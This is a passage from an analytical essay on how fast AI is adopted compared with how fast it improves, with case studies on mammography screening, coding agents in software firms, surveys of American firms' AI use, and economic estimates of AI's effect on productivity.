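In the AI group, radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Recalls use up some of the time saved. Ilse Vejborg, who runs the screening programme in the Danish capital region, calculates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region of Denmark* (2026) that one follow-up examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. By that measure, the 83 extra recalls in the AI group required at most as much work as about 4,150 readings, while AI saved more than 48,000 readings.

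How much the women benefited is less clear, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. If the extra cancers were dangerous and growing quickly, finding them should have reduced the number that turned up between screenings, known as interval cancers. There were 12 per cent fewer interval cancers per woman with AI support, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The result did meet the researchers' goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse.

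They also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. The calculation for each group is:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, this is 338 / (338 + 82). With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the result would still have been 78.4 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of those were harmless, the figure overstates the software's performance. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they could spread, so harmless ones are less likely to explain the whole increase.

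AI reduced the work of screening only where a second radiologist had been reading each mammogram. South Korea's programme uses one radiologist per mammogram, so it had no second reading to save, although a trial there found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. Jean-Philippe Masson, head of the French radiologists' federation, says the tools save no time because a radiologist still has to check the result, according to *Studiu*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. That may well be true where one person reads each scan, but it is wrong about programmes like Sweden's, which use two readers.

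### How screening programmes responded

Some programmes have changed their practice, at very different speeds. The Danish capital region bought and installed Transpara in three months and began using it in November 2021, while MASAI was still recruiting. Transpara acts as first reader for women it rates as low risk, about two-thirds of the total, and one radiologist then reads the mammogram. Two radiologists still read the others. The number of readings fell by 33.5 per cent, and the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70 to 0.82 per cent, but these are year-to-year comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. In February 2026 Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

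An advisory council in Skåne, the Swedish region where MASAI took place, concluded in September 2024 that AI together with one breast radiologist could be used for screening. The council rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality and warned that the software might cost more than it saved, because standard reading costs little per woman (Region Skåne, 2024). By May 2025, at least six Swedish regions planned to introduce AI support (Sjödin, 2025). Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said when the final results appeared that many regions had started and mainly had to connect the software to their existing computer systems.

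Norway is running its own trial, which had recruited about 57,000 of a planned 140,000 women by December 2025, according to the country's public health institute (FHI, 2025). The institute was still discussing how and how fast to introduce AI.

England still requires two specialists to read every mammogram. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing in a trial called EDITH was due to start in April 2025, but NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that the first invitations went out only in 2026. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and an end date of July 2029. The trial compares double reading with using AI to replace the second reader and with using AI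 to sort mammograms by risk. It will also measure costs and compare several makers' software, whereas MASAI tested only one program.

Waiting for trial evidence has a drawback, because more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists said in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial*. But the United States adopted the earlier mammogram software without waiting for such evidence, and paid for it for 17 years.

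### How faster reading can raise demand for scans

Faster reading of scans will reduce radiologists' workload only if the number of scans grows more slowly than reading speed. Hospitals saw a similar speedup in the early 2000s, when they replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38.

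Doctors then ordered more scans, because a result is more useful when it arrives in time to affect treatment. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent. With that increase, total reading hours would have risen by about 26 per cent if radiologists everywhere had become 27 per cent faster, and fallen by about 19 per cent if they had become 98 per cent faster. Scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading does not explain the whole increase.

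Mousa thinks AI could raise demand in the same way. This effect probably does not explain the record hiring of 2025, because radiologists were not using AI enough to have become much faster. In screening, health authorities decide whom to invite and how often, so faster reading would add scans only if they widened the age range or shortened the interval. Some guidelines already recommend screening for women in their late forties and early seventies, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that this will increase radiologists' workload.

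### Whether the tools or the institutions set the pace

On the frontier view, radiologists kept their jobs because the tools were never good enough to replace them. The tools' narrow coverage and weaker results at new hospitals fit this view well. So does a simulation that Vejborg and colleagues ran on 114,421 past screenings before they introduced AI. The program, reading alone and set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists did, produced 5,825 false alarms, compared with 2,107 for the radiologists. That difference is enough to explain why such a system would stay out of use, even without regulators or insurers blocking it. The program has improved since, and a general frontier model might do better still, but the screening trials tested specialised software, so they don't show whether it would.

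The diffusion view fits the screening programmes better. Copenhagen and MASAI used the same version of Transpara, so the software cannot explain why Copenhagen put it into routine use almost three years before Skåne's council approved the approach. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, goes further and says that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a trade-press article that quotes him, disagrees, and the evidence from hospitals supports the article for most kinds of scan.

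Capability seems to have been the first limit on AI doing the whole of a radiologist's job, and the institutional obstacles to that have hardly been tested. But the software was probably good enough by 2021 to do the second reading of a low-risk mammogram, and institutions have determined the pace of adoption since then.

Removing the last human reader would be a harder decision. In Copenhagen, by the end of 2022, radiologists had found 14 cancers among 53,438 screenings that the program rated as low risk. That is one cancer for about every 3,800 readings, or roughly 60 to 190 hours of a radiologist's time. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which only the radiologists had access to. A program that compared old and new images might catch some of them, but a health authority would still have to decide how many missed cancers to accept to save radiologists'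 time.

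## Coding agents in software companies

Adoption of AI should keep up with capability more easily in software companies than anywhere else, because they face few of the obstacles that slow AI down in hospitals. A coding agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits a software project's files and runs the result to check whether it works. A developer can install one in minutes, and no regulator has to approve it first. Automated tests catch many of its mistakes within seconds, and its users are mostly good at judging software.

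AI is now widely used among software developers, by the usual measures. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite a 2026 survey in which over 70 per cent of developers used AI every day. They also studied one software company, where the share of code changes it attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. The share rose fastest after Anthropic released a stronger coding model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

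Spending grew quickly too. Anthropic sells Claude Code, one of the leading coding agents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said it grew by "another few billion" in January 2026. A later figure has weaker support because it comes from one unnamed source. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* reported in August that the total had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Tenfold growth a year would have produced less than $40 billion by then, so if the report is right, growth sped up in 2026, whereas Amodei had guessed that it would slow down.

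Revenue is better evidence of diffusion than a survey, since customers can stop paying. But revenue measures spending, and the benefit to customers may grow much more slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while each developer's output of code changes rose about 1.7 times. Some of the extra spending probably came from developers who switched from Cursor, a rival tool, but most of Anthropic's gain from this customer came from heavier use by people who already had access to AI.

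### Whether slow uptake means missing capability

In the interview, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do something. He compared adopting an AI with hiring a person. An AI can read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share knowledge. Once a firm has found a good model, it can have as many copies as it likes, whereas any new employee may turn out to be a bad hire. Yet firms still hire people, and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages. If integration were the only obstacle, AI should be easier to adopt than people are to hire, so Patel concluded that the models still lacked something important.

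Patel thinks AI models cannot learn on the job. He has tried for years to build tools that do small text tasks for his podcast, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He says the models do these tasks at perhaps seven out of ten and that he cannot coach them over several months as he could an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei replied that even an easy tool takes time to spread. Claude Code is as simple to set up at a large enterprise as at a start-up, yet large enterprises adopt it many months later. Their lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Their leaders have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei described two fast exponentials, one in the models' capability and another, which follows from it, in their diffusion into the economy.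 He expects diffusion to be faster than for any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Patel's comparison leaves out the work already done to make people easy to hire. Firms have standard contracts, reference checks and payroll systems, and courts have long settled who is liable when an employee makes a mistake. Firms are still working most of this out for AI agents, but they only have to do it once. After a security team has approved an agent for ten developers, approving it for another thousand is much less work, so legal review is a poor explanation for a gap that lasts many years. Patel's own example is also hard for Amodei to answer, because Patel runs his own podcast and has no compliance department to slow his adoption of AI.

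Amodei's best evidence is that start-ups and large enterprises can buy the same tool on the same day. As with the Swedish and Danish screening programmes, capability cannot explain why one adopts it before the other unless the tool works less well for the late adopter, which may well be true of coding agents. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Old enterprises have a lot of old code, so some of the caution that Amodei attributes to procurement may come from managers who tried the tool on that code and saw little benefit.

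He also denied that today's systems are already general intelligence held back by slow customers, and conceded that models' unreliability at operating a computer was blocking deployment. He said the institutional delay for coding tools is only months, which makes missing capability the likelier reason agents have not taken over whole jobs.

### What developers produced

Patel also pointed out that a careful trial had found the tools slowed developers down, although developers say the tools make them faster. He could see no "renaissance of software" outside the AI companies.

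*IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. They expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, several generations behind those of 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured results is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

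METR ran another trial with newer tools but reported in February that the results were unreliable (METR 2026). More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not properly time people who ran several agents at once. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier.

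The company that He and colleagues studied comes close to a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

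He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12 per cent came when a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave roughly 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the range of estimates is wide.

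Developers do not seem to have met the target by cheating. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the typical pull request, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how useful the added code was.

Even with such detailed records, the researchers also could not tell whether the gain came from better models or more intensive use. Three new Claude models came out while use was rising steeply. When the researchers tested for an effect of each release, they included a made-up release date in August 2025, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

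Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on about 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. AI reviewed about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but bugs can take longer to appear.

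*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. The review is not wholly reliable. It describes METR's estimate for its original developers as essentially unchanged in the second trial, but the estimate had moved from a 19 per cent slowdown to an 18 per cent time saving.

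### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how developers' output changed when they adopted AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk of undetected AI use in the comparison group. The table shows developers' output after adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of related changes.

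| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. From mid-2025, new apps also became more common in three of the four online stores that the researchers examined, with little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the stores, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

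One weakness of the study is that developers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so just before starting a big project. The study also misses most of the software that companies write for their own use, where agents could be saving money without a public release. Still, if a developer writes 17 times as much code but releases only 30 per cent more software, something other than the speed of writing code is plainly limiting releases.

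An earlier estimate for all programmers, including non-users, is smaller still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions (the small building blocks of programs) in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. Their data predate most use of the agents in the table.

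### The bottleneck formula

Simple arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, explains much of this pattern. Suppose a job takes one day, and AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times faster. The accelerated part now takes *s*/*k* of a day, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If writing code takes up half of a one-day job and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 days, which is about 1.8 times faster.

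| Share of work accelerated (s) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times as fast (k = 10) | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once coding is ten times faster, further gains in coding speed add little. If *s*, the share of work that AI speeds up, is 0.5, going from ten times to a hundred times raises the total speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. Raising *s* to 0.6, for instance by having AI do some of the testing, brings the total to 2.2 with coding still only ten times faster. At 0.9, the total is 5.3. So an AI that can do more kinds of work is worth much more than one that does the same work faster.

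Amodei similarly called AI writing 90 per cent of the lines of code "a very weak criterion", and said that a system that did 90 per cent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, would be quite different. In February he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent. The formula gives about the same speed-up if AI makes a sixth of the work ten times faster.

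The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before. At the company in He and colleagues' study, faster coding gave reviewers more to read. If this makes the unaccelerated half of a job take a fifth longer, the speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. But people can change how they work to do more of what has become faster. A team might build three rough versions of a feature instead of arguing about which to build.

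Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, extra input cannot make up for the shortage at all, and the formula holds exactly. Demirer and colleagues' results fit an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple model where people can freely move their time to the slower steps, an elasticity of 0.25 would raise the speed-up from 1.8-fold to about 2.0-fold. But the estimate describes how companies worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and a company designed around agents from the start might be more flexible.

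### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He treats most production as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest task limits the total, just as one faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He calculates that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of the economy. The bottleneck formula also gives a gain of at most about 2 per cent when *s* = 0.02, however large *k* becomes.

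Jones's historical work also shows how much can come from widening *s*, so this is less of an argument for the diffusion view than it may sound. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks. The exact number is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

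In simulations of future growth, if AI continues the historical pattern, the United States grows by only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, compared with about 2 per cent now. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even in that scenario, this happens only when machines take over the last of the weak links.

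Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. Some critics accept the weak-links argument but dispute its timing. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30 per cent because it assumes automation will come sooner. Past automation cannot settle this, since no earlier machine could learn a new office job by reading the instructions. Software development can provide an early test, because releases should begin to catch up with commits if AI keeps taking over the slow steps.

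### Whether AI could do its own integration

Most of the obstacles Amodei lists are office work, such as writing the security assessment, changing the permissions and rewriting the old program that checks code before release. A capable enough agent could do this work too, and then better models would speed up their own adoption. In the formula, integration would move from the part of the work that stays slow to the part that AI accelerates.

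The company in He and colleagues' study made some progress towards this. When human reviewers could not keep up, it gave much of the reviewing to AI, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. This took less than a year. But the company was working on its own code and could make the change without asking a regulator or an insurer. It also accepted that people would look at less of what it shipped.

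Approval is harder to automate than paperwork. An agent could draft a security assessment in a minute, but the officer who signs it is accountable for any breach and will want time to read it. The agent also needs access to the firm's systems before it can do the integration, and the assessment is supposed to determine whether it gets that access. Amodei's example has a milder form of this problem. He says the model can rewrite the old checking program, but "I have to tell the model to do that".

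Better capability can still shorten the wait because companies lose more by delaying. Amodei says many enterprises now shortcut their usual procurement because Claude Code is so productive, whereas they moved much more slowly when Anthropic was selling them plain access to its models. New firms have fewer old procedures to change, and if they can produce the same software with far fewer people, established companies will have to speed up their approvals or lose business. But agents can't give either kind of firm's customers more time to try new apps.

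## AI use in American firms and its effect on productivity

Software companies can adopt AI more easily than firms in most other industries. Estimates of adoption across the American economy at the end of 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 per cent, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted as use.

The Census Bureau measures firms' AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Roughly 20,000 answer. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a web page by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the results for healthcare and for all industries. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weights the answers by how many people each firm employs. Allen (2026), in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals and a survey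 of senior executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how much time they spend using AI themselves. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* counts large firms that have moved agents, which are AI programs that carry out whole tasks, beyond the trial stage.

| What is counted | Newest value | What it leaves out | Source |
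|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, worldwide | over 800 million (October 2025) | Purpose and amount of use | OpenAI |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% (to 1 November 2026) | Size of firm, amount of use | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% (winter 2025–26) | Whether a given employee uses it | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% (November 2025) | Whether a given employee uses it | Allen |
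| Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41%, or 12% daily (November 2025) | Hours, other kinds of AI | Allen |
| Executives' own use | 1.5 hours a week (early 2026) | Everyone below them | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling agents | 40% (August 2026) | Smaller firms, results | McKinsey |

### Why the counts disagree

Allen thinks the largest part of the disagreement comes from sampling. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm equally will therefore give a much lower figure for AI use than one that counts workers.

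This seems to explain less of the gap than Allen supposes. The Census Bureau's own weighting raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent, still 46 points below the executives' survey from about the same time. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the Census Bureau's question, which covers only the past two weeks and which firms may take to mean substantial use. About a tenth of its respondents say they do not know. Allen also suggests that senior executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

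The wording of a survey question can affect estimates of AI use as much as sampling does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17 per cent. The figure for manufacturers rose from about 5 to 12 per cent, presumably because many of them used AI in the office and not on the factory floor. Because the new wording caused the jump, joining the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

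The old wording also produced a false alarm in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at the largest firms appeared to be falling. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, average AI use at firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

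The survey question changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent in one survey, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. Among firms that answered yes or no, however, the share using AI rose from about 27 to 28 per cent. The new name probably confused some respondents, although nobody has shown this.

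Surveys of selected groups can be much more misleading. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners in August 2026 and found that 86 per cent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census averages for firms with fewer than 50 employees are 21 to 24 per cent. People who sign up for a business course are more likely to try new tools. Even in this group, only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

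The best measure for judging AI's effect on productivity would be the share of work done with it, but this is also the hardest to find. The August 2024 survey implied that AI was used in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The executives' 1.5 hours a week are just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, but executives may use AI more or less than their staff.

### Whether adoption is unusually fast

Narayanan and Kapoor think most claims of rapid AI adoption confuse adoption with access. They write in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that "deployment is not diffusion", and they want to know how many people use a new capability, for how long and for what.

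Narayanan and Kapoor's main target is a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. They object to nearly every comparison in it. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, so they were bound to start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Apps such as Threads have grown as fast as ChatGPT and then disappointed. The chart also stops after two months, when early adopters had opened accounts but hardly anyone had reorganised their work. They add that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users.

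They are right that diffusion can't be judged from two months of sign-ups. Their remark about the following year has held up less well, since OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and curiosity about a launch doesn't explain weekly use on that scale.

Statistics about professions have a similar weakness. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

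The best evidence for fast adoption comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who compared generative AI with personal computers and the internet. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the claim that AI was adopted as widely in two years as the internet was in around five. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without training, which is plausible even though Anthropic sells AI.

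Bick and colleagues also run the survey of individuals that Allen uses, and it suggests that frequent use is growing as well as casual use. In the year to November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI in their job grew by 31 per cent and the share using it daily grew by 32 per cent, though daily use was still rare.

American firms have become better at predicting their own AI adoption. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed found that in late 2023 AI use grew about half as fast as firms had expected. More recently, firms have slightly underestimated their adoption. In the six months to May 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI within half a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by 1 November 25 per cent were using it.

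People seem to have started using AI quickly by historical standards, but firms have been slower to reorganise around it, as they were with electric motors. Deloitte surveyed 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries for a 2026 study. In IO+'s news report on the results, *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026), 81 per cent say AI has sped up decisions and execution, but only 15 per cent have redesigned jobs extensively. At some firms, employees work faster and then wait for the same approvals as before. Appel and colleagues similarly found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information about the business, which for some firms may require costly work on their data first.

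### Acemoglu's estimate and what moves it

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a short formula to estimate what all this would do for productivity. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the whole economy gains by the saving multiplied by that part's share of output:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

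Acemoglu put the share of tasks affected by AI at 4.6 per cent and the average cost saving at 14.4 per cent, which multiply to a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for the gain in gross domestic product as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. This is higher because firms would also invest more.

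AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by value, and Acemoglu expected firms to find it worthwhile in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. To estimate the cost saving on these tasks, he multiplied the labour cost reduction found in experiments, about 27 per cent, by labour's share of the cost of the work, which is a little over half. The 20 and 27 per cent figures depend on AI's capability, while the 23 per cent figure depends mainly on adoption, although cheaper models would also raise it.

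Nobody has measured all of these inputs for the models of late 2026, but newer or more generous figures show how the result changes. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a study of how rapid automation might cause a recession, cites a 2023 estimate that language models could help substantially with about half of workers' tasks, and experiments in which AI sped up tasks by 14 to 56 per cent. A 40 per cent saving in labour costs is therefore optimistic but conceivable. For adoption, the table uses the employment-weighted Census figure of 32 per cent.

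| Case | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More tasks | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| More adoption | 20% | 32% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| Both | 50% | 32% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Both, with larger savings | 50% | 32% | 21% | 3.4% |

The capability inputs affect the result most here, but part of the rise from 20 to 50 per cent comes from a looser definition of what AI can help with. The adoption figure is also too generous, since a firm that uses AI somewhere does not use it for every suitable task. As a check based on hours, if everyone used AI as much as the executives do, it would already touch just under 4 per cent of work, close to the 4.6 per cent that Acemoglu expected after ten years. At his average saving, that would be worth about 0.5 per cent. This rough estimate suggests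 he was too pessimistic about the pace, even if he turns out to be right about the saving per task.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their median is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, and their range is 0.07 to 1.24 points. In Chen's long-run ceilings, AI can do 60 per cent of tasks and firms automate 80 per cent of those, or 48 per cent of all tasks. At Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 per cent per task, the gain would be 6.9 per cent, about the same as ten years of growth at Aghion and Bunel's median. To reach that median, firms would have to go from using AI for a few per cent of work to using it for nearly half within a decade, or save much more on each task.

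All these estimates count only the savings from doing existing work more cheaply. A new drug or a new kind of software would add value without lowering the cost of any current task. People might also move to new tasks. When MIT asked Acemoglu what those would be, he said he did not think anyone knew yet.

The largest omission from Acemoglu's estimate is AI's effect on research. A one-off saving raises the level of output, while faster research could raise its growth rate for many years. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. It suggests that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields came to rely on computing power. That is a conjecture. Acemoglu's number is still a reasonable estimate of the narrower effect he calculated, but it is a poor basis for saying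 that AI will have little effect overall. His estimate also omits the early part of the J-curve and the weak links between tasks, both of which would lower the early gains.

### How adoption grows over time

Acemoglu's formula gives a total after ten years and leaves out the path. Economists usually model that path as a logistic curve, which starts slowly, is steepest in the middle and flattens towards a ceiling. Chen applies it to the share of automatable tasks that firms have in fact automated:

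d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

automated share of all tasks = s × d(t)

D is the ceiling, k is the speed of diffusion, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and s is the share of tasks AI is technically able to do.

Suppose AI can do 30 per cent of tasks and firms have automated 20 per cent of those, so that AI does 6 per cent of all work. Doubling either capability or adoption while the other stays fixed raises that share to 12 per cent (60 per cent times 20 per cent, or 30 per cent times 40 per cent). The multiplication alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the frontier view or the diffusion view.

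Over longer periods the two cases diverge. If adoption stayed at 20 per cent, even an AI that could do every task would do only 20 per cent of the work. If capability instead stayed at 30 per cent and adoption followed the curve, with a ceiling of 80 per cent and k = 0.5 a year, adoption would double in 2.2 years and reach 78 per cent after ten, when AI would do about 24 per cent of the work. When capability is far ahead of use, the economy can gain a lot from wider use of existing models.

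Supporters of the frontier view would reject the assumption that capability does not affect k and D. If better models doubled the speed of diffusion, adoption would double in 1.1 years. New firms could also matter. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that AI adoption will level off as integration becomes costly and regulation arrives. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, accepts this for existing firms but points out that small new firms could take their customers. The share of firms using AI might then stay low while their share of sales rose.

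The effects of diffusion and frontier capability are hard to separate. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 per cent. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from better models or from people learning to delegate.

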